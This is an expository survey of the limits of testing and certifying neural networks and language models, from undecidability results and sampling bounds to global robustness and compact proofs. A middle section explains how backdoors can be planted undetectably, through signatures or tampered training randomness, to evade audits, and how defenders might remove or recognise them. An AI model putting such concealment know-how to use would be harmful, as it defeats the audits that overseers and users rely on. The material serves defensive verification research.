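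Their proof relies on attention being able to multiply. Take a six-token input with three a's, two b's and an end marker. If the first layer attends equally to all tokens, it can compute the share of a's, which is 3/6 = 1/2. The model then writes 1/2 at each b and 0 everywhere else. The second layer averages these numbers and gets (1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 1/6. This equals (3 × 2)/6², the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by the square of the input length.

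With such products, a transformer can test whether the token counts solve a polynomial equation. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An algorithm that could decide whether any given transformer outputs yes for at least one input would solve this problem too, so it can't exist. Two layers are enough for this result because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones, but the result doesn't hold for one layer.

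Even a simple equation can have a solution that testing would be unlikely to find. For example, a model could output yes exactly when x² − 61y² = 1, where x is the number of a's, y is the number of b's and y is at least 1. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest input for which the model outputs yes is about two billion tokens long.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all these transformers, but it does not rule out a proof for a particular one. It also applies only when inputs can be of unlimited length and numerical precision grows with that length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that the question becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic. In some cases it is still NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability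 in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar limits for recurrent models, for which the question is decidable under two natural restrictions, with a complexity like that for transformers.

### When the prompt length is limited

If prompts have a maximum length, a program can in principle try them all, so the remaining problem is time. A leaking prompt is quick to verify by running the model on it. Feng and Stiller show that proving no such prompt exists is *co-NP-complete* in general for models that choose their output without randomness. Most computer scientists believe that the problem classes NP and co-NP are different. If they are, no proof system can provide a reasonably short and quickly checkable certificate for every safe model. Certification can be harder still if the model samples tokens and feeds them into later steps, because the verifier may also have to count the random choices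 that lead to a leak.

Some simple designs avoid the difficulty. Suppose that a model has one attention head with a fixed query, and that each token contributes a weight b and a value v that depend only on the token and its position. The model leaks if

β + Σ b v / Σ b > 0

where β is a constant and the sums run over the positions. The weights are positive, so multiplying by Σ b gives the equivalent condition

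Σ b (v + β) > 0

Each position now has its own term, so the verifier can find the token that makes each term largest separately. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this means evaluating a million terms. If the largest terms add up to zero or less, none of the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts leaks.

The method still works if earlier layers let each token interact with a few neighbours, but the verifier then has to consider combinations of tokens. A window of two tokens has 2.5 billion combinations, and a window of three has about 10¹⁴. For a fixed vocabulary, verification time remains polynomial in the prompt length if the window grows no faster than the logarithm of that length.

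With a second attention head, the best token at each position can no longer be chosen separately. The condition then contains two fractions, and clearing both denominators multiplies sums over different positions. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is co-NP-complete in this case, although their construction may need extremely small differences between logits. With two layers that each attend to the whole prompt, the problem is hard even when those differences are much larger and each layer has only one head. These results concern worst-case weights, and a trained model may have structure that makes a proof easier.

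## What do certified samples say about inputs nobody has checked?

An auditor cannot check 10⁹⁴ prompts, but can check a random sample and use statistics to bound how often the model fails on the rest. This bound is distributional, meaning that it applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. It does not show which of the unchecked inputs fail.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that the auditor draws n inputs independently from a distribution P, and a sound checker certifies all of them. Let p be the probability that an input from P would not get a certificate. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest remaining value satisfies

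(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

If the checker certifies all 1,000 sampled inputs, the 95% upper bound on the share of inputs it would fail to certify is 0.3%. A service that receives a million such inputs a day could still receive 3,000 that the checker would fail to certify. Since the checker is sound, the same bound applies to the share of inputs that violate the specification, though that share may be much lower. If the checker had failed on one of the 1,000 inputs, the bound would have been 0.47%.

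To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the auditor needs about three billion draws without a failure. This takes 35 days at 1,000 checks per second, but about 9,500 years of computing at 100 seconds per certificate, which is a realistic figure for the most precise verifiers on small text models.

The same formula applies to ordinary tests, so certificates don't improve the statistical step. But with local certificates, the auditor counts inputs that lack a certified ball. The 0.3% is then an upper bound on the share of such inputs, so the claim also covers small perturbations of typical inputs.

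### When the next input is not a random draw

The derivation multiplies n probabilities, which requires independent draws. If the 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and prompts from the same template always behave alike, the auditor effectively has 50 draws and a bound of about 6%. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same 1,000 prompts also breaks the assumption, because the model then depends on the sample.

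The distribution must also stay the same after the audit. If the total variation distance between P and the distribution of later user inputs is Λ, the failure rate can rise to p + Λ. Nobody can measure Λ before those inputs arrive, but if it were 0.05, a bound of 0.3% would become 5.3%.

An attacker changes the distribution as much as possible. Suppose the model fails on one prompt in a billion under P. It passes an audit of 1,000 prompts with probability 99.9999%, but an attacker who finds one failing prompt and sends it repeatedly gets a failure every time. The bound is still correct for P, but the attacker's prompts don't come from P. A run-time check avoids this problem because it examines the prompt the attacker sends.

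### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also uses a sample to support a claim about the next input. It returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

The method uses a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input. A program computes this score for the correct answers to N calibration examples and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the threshold as the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With N = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the program returns every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

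The proof requires the 99 calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. The set misses the right answer only if the rank is above 90, which happens with probability 10%. The argument holds even for a poor model, but the sets are then large.

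The 10% is an average over inputs. If 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard, a method that succeeds on every easy one and fails on every hard one meets the guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that averages can hide such differences in language models. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution, and looks for achievable compromises. One compromise is to adapt the threshold to the prompt. In a test that calibrated questions about inventions and landmarks together, the standard and adaptive methods both reached the target overall, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each category.

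A pointwise certificate covers the input being checked and does not require exchangeability. But it does require a formal specification, whereas conformal prediction can use any examples with known correct answers, including factual questions.

Researchers have extended conformal prediction to inputs that differ from the calibration data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) handles inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. It bounds how far the score can move within a ball around the input and enlarges the prediction set accordingly, so a local certificate restores the average guarantee. Neither approach covers every change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack through social conformity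 that leaves the input unchanged, so weights based on the input all equal 1 and reweighting has no effect.

### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use sampled local checks to make a claim about a whole classifier. For each input x they record the confidence conf(x), which is the softmax probability of the predicted class, and the robustness rob(x), which is the distance to the nearest input with a different class. A classifier is approximately globally robust for a confidence κ and a radius ρ if

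Pr[ rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ ] < ε

for X drawn from the data distribution. The "probably" refers to a further probability, δ, that the sample is misleading.

The reasoning behind the 3/n rule is enough for one pair (ρ, κ), but Blohm and colleagues want a statement that holds for all pairs at once, so that they can read off a radius for any confidence level from a single sample. They plot each sampled input as a point in a plane, with robustness and confidence as its coordinates. The counterexamples for a given pair fill one corner of the plane, where robustness is below ρ and confidence is at least κ. A sample is an *ε-net* if it has a point in every such corner whose probability is at least ε. If an ε-net has no point in a corner, the probability of that corner is therefore below ε.

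The number of draws needed to make an ε-net likely depends on ε, δ and how complicated the regions are. These corners are equally simple for every classifier, so the sample size does not depend on the number of classes, the size of the network or the number of input dimensions. The number of boxes needed to cover a domain does depend on the number of input dimensions. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 989,534 images, about 19 times as many as a single pair would need.

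The final guarantee is weaker than ε because it covers only confident predictions. Blohm and colleagues divide ε by p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence of at least κ. With p_min = 0.01, up to 1% of the predictions at or above a given confidence may be less robust than claimed, and an attacker can look for the inputs that produce them.

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 image classifiers with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters, and compared each guarantee with 10,000 test images. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee. They suspect that most of the 19 exceptions came from differences between the sampled images and the test images. They had made the sample by adding random noise to a limited set of images, so it only imitated independent draws from the real distribution.

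Small differences of this kind can matter a great deal. If the total variation between the sampled distribution and the real one is Λ, the bound becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

With the values above, Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%.

For the largest networks, Blohm and colleagues estimated robustness with an attack that searches for a nearby input of a different class. The attack may miss a closer one, so these runs don't prove a safe radius even for the sampled images. The largest network they checked with a sound verifier had about 1.7 million parameters. With that verifier, they used 31,635 images and accepted a bound of 5%, and each run on this network took about four hours. Larger networks don't require more sampled images, but each certificate takes longer to compute.

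### What BlockCert proves and what it measures

Measurements on a sample can also enter a proof as its assumptions. In BlockCert, Andric rebuilds each block of a transformer in an explicit format that a small program can run, then bounds the difference between the original model F and the rebuilt model F̂. For a model with N blocks, the bound is

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σ ε_i × L_(i+1) × … × L_N

where the sum runs over all blocks. The theorem requires that block i and its copy differ by at most ε_i on every input, and that block j and its copy both have Lipschitz constant at most L_j. As in the analysis of rounding errors, later blocks magnify the error of each earlier one.

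Andric applied the theorem to TinyLlama, a language model with 22 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters. Some parts of the bound are much better supported than others.

| Part of the bound | Support |
|---|---|
| The inequality | Proved in the proof assistant Lean |
| ε_i, required for every input | Measured on ten prompts, 251 tokens in total |
| Lipschitz constants of feed-forward networks | Certified for five blocks, within a ball of radius 1 |
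| Lipschitz constants of whole blocks, required for every input | Assumed |

The conclusion therefore holds only if no unseen prompt produces a larger error than the ten prompts did, and nobody has proved this. The measured values may also be too small. The theorem requires the largest error at any token, which Andric lists as 0.024 for block 15. But Andric gives the block's mean error on the same prompts as 0.0238, so the true maximum is probably higher.

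Even with correct values, the bound would be too large to be useful. Andric's estimates of the constants for five whole blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all later blocks had a constant of 160,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block would add more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound. The largest error Andric measured in the rebuilt model was about 2.13. When Andric altered block 15, the change grew only about tenfold over the remaining six blocks.

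Certification is statistical here too. In the TinyLlama tests, a block can qualify if its error is within a small tolerance on 94% of the sampled tokens and the change has little effect on the model's loss. For block 15, the lowest share of tokens within tolerance was about 91%, on a prompt with a cluster of safety-related phrases, although the loss there hardly changed. The copies also use the original weights, so the measured errors come only from running the same calculation in a different program.

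### How one extra gate can hide an exception

A statistical bound tolerates a small share of failures, but an auditor who wants to rule out every failure may need to see exponentially many correct answers. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how small a certificate can be, where a certificate is a set of labelled examples that proves a model computes the intended function on every input. The minimum size depends on which other functions the model could be computing.

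Suppose inputs have n bits, and choose t of them. These t bits can form 2ᵗ patterns. For each pattern, define a "deceiver" that agrees with the intended function except on inputs that contain the pattern, where it gives at least some wrong answers. Every input contains exactly one of the patterns, so each example can rule out at most one deceiver. The auditor therefore needs at least 2ᵗ examples to rule them all out. With t = n = 60, that is more than 10¹⁸ examples.

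The deceivers need very few extra components. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis consider circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. In a circuit with at least two layers, one additional gate can detect the pattern and override the final output through a large weight. For a transformer, one more attention head in the last layer and six more entries in the residual stream are enough, although the proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages only the positions with the highest score. For some functions, an auditor needs only polynomially many examples if they know that the model belongs to the smaller class, but exponentially many if it could belong to the larger one.

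Even if the auditor tolerates a number of wrong inputs that grows polynomially with n, the required number of examples is still exponential. Polynomially many examples are enough if the auditor tolerates a fixed share of wrong inputs, in line with the 3/n rule, but for 60-bit inputs a share of 0.1% is about 10¹⁵ wrong answers.

The theorem would still apply if a pointwise certificate proved each output, because a labelled example already gives the output at that input. It doesn't cover proofs that use the weights to establish results for many inputs together.

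Such exceptions also occur without an attacker. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers at each of three sizes to recognise whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. None made an error in the training or validation checks, each of which used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers.

| Bits per number | Models with errors on new pairs | Median errors among those models |
|---|---|---|
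| 8 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made the same error. Ten examples would expose them all, but only if the auditor already knew which inputs triggered the errors. An auditor who sampled at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

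A malicious developer can place exceptions deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on a random sample, but the developer may have built in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the final digits of the requested amount.

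Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether inconspicuous parts of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The altered classifier would pass every practical test, and the 3/n bound would be correct, since ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature.

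Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, for certain networks with one hidden layer. The developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, even given the weights and the training data.

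Undetectable backdoors limit certificates as well as tests. Suppose that a training algorithm produces perfectly robust classifiers, and that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them that gives every input a close neighbour with a different answer. A sound checker can't issue a local certificate that reaches this neighbour. If the checker is also efficient, it must almost always fail on the honest classifier too, even though that classifier is robust, because otherwise it could distinguish the two. Conversely, if an efficient checker certifies most inputs of honestly trained classifiers, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind within the certified radius.

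*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to deep networks. The altered and unaltered models have nearly the same probability distribution, so no one can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with almost identical outputs. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. Ordinary transformers don't have this structure. The paper also mentions a construction by other researchers that covers some language models, but it relies on cryptographic tools that are far from practical.

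### Removing or recognising a backdoor

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the results. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the answer is right more than half the time. The defender repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for a particular x and y gains little, because P receives different, random-looking inputs.

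The method works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of bits, but no such structure is known for acceptable answers to arbitrary prompts. They also explain that randomized smoothing is not an effective defence because it queries the model near the input, and an attacker can corrupt that entire neighbourhood without noticeably affecting average accuracy.

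Another option is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function f, then receives a random trigger x* and must produce a function that differs from f at x* but agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with x*, and must say which.

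With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. With limited computing power, the defender can win for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. The trigger is chosen at random, which helps the defender, because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

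The attacker's means of access also matter. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the rule that identifies triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor.

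Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers in training. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get.

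### Certificates for unfamiliar data

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, prove that for ReLU networks, under mild conditions, inputs sufficiently far from the training data get a certificate. An operator therefore can't rely on a drop in the share of certified inputs to reveal that the incoming data has changed.

Far from the training data, a ReLU network is linear along almost every direction, and the gap between the class scores keeps growing. For example, suppose the scores of two classes are 2x + 1 and x + 3, and all training inputs lie between 0 and 5. The first class leads by x − 2, so an input of 4 can move by almost 2 before the answer changes, while an input of 1,000 can move by almost 998.

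Certificates help identify errors on familiar data. Franco and colleagues report that, for small networks that classify traffic signs, requiring a modest certified radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images but only 11% of the correctly classified ones. This advantage shrank when they altered the images. The table gives, for one network, the approximate probability that a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one. A value of 50% means the radius contains no information about correctness.

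| Test images | Accuracy | Larger radius for the correct image |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Shrunk by a random amount | 38.6% | 54.4% |

Franco and colleagues also gave the networks images of entirely different things. One traffic-sign network had received extra training to make it less confident on foreign images. When they compared a traffic sign with a photograph of an animal or vehicle, the photograph had the larger certified radius for this network about 81% of the time, but the network's ordinary confidence score separated the two groups almost perfectly. For traffic-sign networks without the extra training, the certified radius separated the groups only slightly better than chance. It did better for networks trained on handwritten digits, sometimes matching standard detection methods.

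The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because softmax is not piecewise linear and normalisation largely removes the effect of scaling up a vector. The experiments did not include transformers either, so it is unknown whether certificates for text models behave the same way. For the traffic-sign network with extra training, the certified fraction could have risen as foreign images replaced the traffic signs.

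## Can a guarantee for every input be proved from the weights?

Testing a sample of inputs can miss rare failures, which an attacker can search for. A proof that uses the weights to reason about many inputs at once can rule out such failures. Researchers have found such proofs for small networks, for networks designed to be easy to analyse, and for systems that discard any output they can't bound. Nobody has one for the overall behaviour of an ordinary large language model.

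### Letting a classifier abstain

A classifier that outputs more than one class cannot be robust at every input of a connected domain, and a similar limit applies to text. Replacing one token at a time turns any 20-token prompt into any other in at most 20 steps. If no single replacement ever changed the answer, all 20-token prompts would get the same answer.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by adding a class, ⊥, for abstentions. They call a classifier ε-globally robust if any two inputs at most ε apart receive the same class, unless at least one receives ⊥.

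To build such a classifier, let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for the score of class i over the whole domain, and suppose that class j has the highest score, y_j. Moving the input by at most ε can lower y_j by at most K_j ε and raise a rival's score y_i by at most K_i ε. The network therefore computes

y_⊥ = max [ y_i + (K_i + K_j) ε ]

over all rivals i, and answers j only if y_j is larger than y_⊥. This is the same as requiring that, for every rival,

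(y_j − y_i) / (K_i + K_j) > ε

With scores of 7 and 4 and constants of 5, the left-hand side is 0.3. The network answers if ε is 0.2 and abstains if ε is 0.4.

The constants, which hold for every input, and the scores from a single run together give a local certificate around that run's input. The network makes the same check on every input, which is enough for a global guarantee. Suppose it checks for a radius of ε/2 and returns A at one input and B at another at most ε away. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the original classifier would have to return both A and B there, which is impossible.

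### Training for a small constant

The check is useless if the constants are huge, because the network then abstains on almost every input. For a conventionally trained classifier of small colour photographs, Leino and colleagues multiplied the constants of the layers and obtained an upper bound of about 12 million. For a network trained with the ⊥ class, the same method gave 15.8. This was at most 44% too high, since they showed that that network's true constant was at least 11.0.

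Training has this effect because ⊥ is never the correct label. Whenever the network is too steep to certify a training image, it outputs ⊥ and the loss goes up.

Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant can in principle certify as much as local constants computed separately around each input. If a classifier is robust within ε at each of a finite set of points, any two points with different answers are more than 2ε apart. A new classifier can then place its boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to this boundary as its score. The score changes at a rate of at most 1 everywhere and exceeds ε at every point in the set, so the global constant certifies them all. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it.

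The guarantee lowered accuracy on test photographs from 85.7% with conventional training to 77.0%. The network's answer was both correct and certified at a Euclidean radius of about 0.14 for 58.4% of the photographs. Randomized smoothing reached 64.2% on this measure, but its certificates can be wrong with a small probability, and certifying the test set took about ten hours. The network with the ⊥ class took 0.4 seconds because it computes its constants once, after training.

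### Networks with a constant of 1

Many later designs fix the constant of every layer at 1, usually by making the weight matrices *orthogonal*, meaning they preserve the length of every vector. The product rule then gives 1 for the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. If a network's vector of scores has Lipschitz constant 1 in the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the whole vector.

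A large margin does not establish robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In one comparison on a single image, a conventional network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Until recently these networks were small, mostly with no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, by up to 8% at radius 1. Earlier methods converted ordinary parameters into orthogonal matrices at every training step. LipNeXt's optimiser instead moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

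LipNeXt leaves out attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. It passes information between positions by shifting some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges that do this. But unlike attention, a shift can't vary which positions it reads from according to the input.

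According to Brau and colleagues, the versions of attention with a finite constant have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. More training data helps slowly; in one study of small photographs, doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures distance in token insertions, deletions and replacements, and certifies a number of such edits in a single run. All these certificates also require the constant the program computes to be a true upper bound, and faulty software may compute one that is too small.

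### Requiring robustness only at high confidence

The other repair applies the requirement only to confident predictions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* compares two versions. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence, and a tiny change to the image switches the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric version forbids this because one of the predictions is confident. The symmetric version allows it because it forbids only disagreements between two confident predictions. An operator who discards every prediction below the threshold needs only the symmetric version, and the resulting system is globally robust in the sense of Leino and colleagues, where ⊥ represents a discarded prediction.

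A verifier for either version has to follow two inputs at once. For inputs x and y between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, the method writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45 e₁ + 0.05 e₂
y = 0.5 + 0.45 e₁ + 0.05 e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ lie between −1 and 1. The shared multiplier e₁ keeps the inputs close together, and the other two let them differ. The program carries the difference, 0.05(e₂ − e₃), through the network as a separate zonotope. This avoids a form of the dependency problem. In one example, computing bounds for two runs on the same input and subtracting them leaves a possible difference of up to 1, whereas following the difference directly gives zero.

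If the result is inconclusive, the program splits the range of one multiplier and tries again. The earlier verifier for this property handled at most 15 ReLU neurons. The table gives some results for the new verifier, with a perturbation of 0.001 per input and a time limit of two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Confidence threshold | Asymmetric proof | Symmetric proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
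| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.8 | Timed out | 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity recognition from body sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |

A higher threshold makes the proof easier because fewer pairs of inputs have to agree, but the operator must discard more predictions. With a perturbation of 0.01, the program found a counterexample for the activity network at a threshold of 0.6 and proved the symmetric property at 0.9. This perturbation is also very small, since the inputs are scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1.

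For ACAS Xu, the proof covers a box in which three of the five inputs vary only within narrow ranges, so "global" here means every pair of points in that box. The activity network's training made it easier to verify. All the networks are simple feed-forward ones. Extending the method to a transformer would require good bounds on the difference between two softmax outputs.

### A proof that a transformer finds the largest number

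Robust answers can still be wrong, so *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy instead. It studies 151 transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward network or normalisation. The average model is right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Because it gets about 13,000 wrong, the most anyone can prove is that it is right on a large share of the inputs.

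Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that, for any model of this design, a certain program never returns a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The calculation is the record of running that program on one set of weights. Retraining the model means rerunning the program, but the theorem still applies. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Running the model on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

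A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the model works. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find this out by studying the weights. In this model, the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by 1, its score increases by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 20, 20, 21, 20, the 21 therefore gets about 53% of the attention. It would get 77% if two of the 20s were replaced by much smaller numbers. The hard cases are inputs with many numbers just below the largest.

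The first shortcut uses the structure of a single attention head. Fix the largest number, the last number and some wrong answer. If order has no effect, the lead of the wrong answer over the right one has the form

β + Σ b v / Σ b

as in Feng and Stiller's model of leaks with one attention head. Multiplying by Σ b gives a separate term for each position, so the same number is the worst choice for every position that is still free. The program therefore needs to examine only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, to prove that the model is right on 3, 40, 17, 25, it looks at inputs whose largest number is 40 and whose last number is 25, with the other places filled from 40, 25 and either 3 or 17. Order does have a small effect in the trained models, and the program allows for the worst case. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every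 input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% for the average model.

To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid checking every triple of numbers. It instead bounds parts of the model separately and adds the worst cases, even if no input could produce them together. Rearranging the parts first can tighten the resulting bound. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The separate minimums are 0 and −10.1, which add up to −10.1. If the program first moves the second part's average over z, which is −y, into the first part, the minimums become 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum, −0.1.

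The table gives average results for lists of 4 and 20 numbers.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Proved accuracy | Operations, 20 numbers | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Not feasible |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Separate parts, averages moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Separate parts only | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |

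Running the model on every input of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, whereas the proof with at most three different numbers took less than two minutes. Understanding the mechanism made this proof feasible, but the shortest proofs certify much lower performance than the models achieve.

### Small errors that add up in the proof

The quality of the explanation also affects the bound. The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number being read. In the matrix of scores, this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. Some of the short proofs keep only this pattern and bound the remainder. Gross and colleagues found that these proofs gave better bounds for models where this pattern was more dominant.

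The remainder can also make the error bound too loose for a proof to guarantee anything. The score matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, each with a main pattern and a small remainder. If the program simplifies each matrix before multiplying them, it has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of many layers also makes the bound too loose. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates that assume typical behaviour, but these would no longer be proofs.

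Gross and colleagues said they would next study a one-layer model with a feed-forward network, trained on modular addition. Later guarantees for larger models have come mostly from restricting the system. Mohsenvand's proof of exact arithmetic, for instance, relied on limiting the information available to the model, not on explaining its weights. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that using explanations to shorten proofs for large models depends on whether anyone can obtain sufficiently detailed and accurate ones.

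### Bounding one response under every prompt

A developer can also avoid analysing the large model. Emde and colleagues propose an algorithm called VALID for chatbots that should stay within one subject. It adds a small *guide* model trained only on text about that subject. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to each response y without seeing the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence G(y).

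Let L(y|x) be the probability that the large model gives response y to prompt x, and let N be the number of tokens in y. VALID works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the large model.
2. Return y if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y), where k is a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to T times in total, and then abstain.

The bound follows in a few lines. For a given prompt, a particular response y either passes the test in step 2 or fails it. If it fails, the system never returns it. If it passes, the chance of drawing it in any one round is L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) G(y). There are at most T rounds, so the probability M(y|x) that the system returns y satisfies

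M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt.

With k = 3, T = 1 and an off-topic response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.01 under the guide, the bound is 2⁶⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²². If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the large model give each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, VALID rejects the response, because 0.5 is 50 times the guide's probability and the test allows a factor of only 2³ = 8 per token. To get the response accepted, the attacker would need a prompt that lowers the probability to an average of at most 0.08 per token, and the large model would then almost never produce the response.

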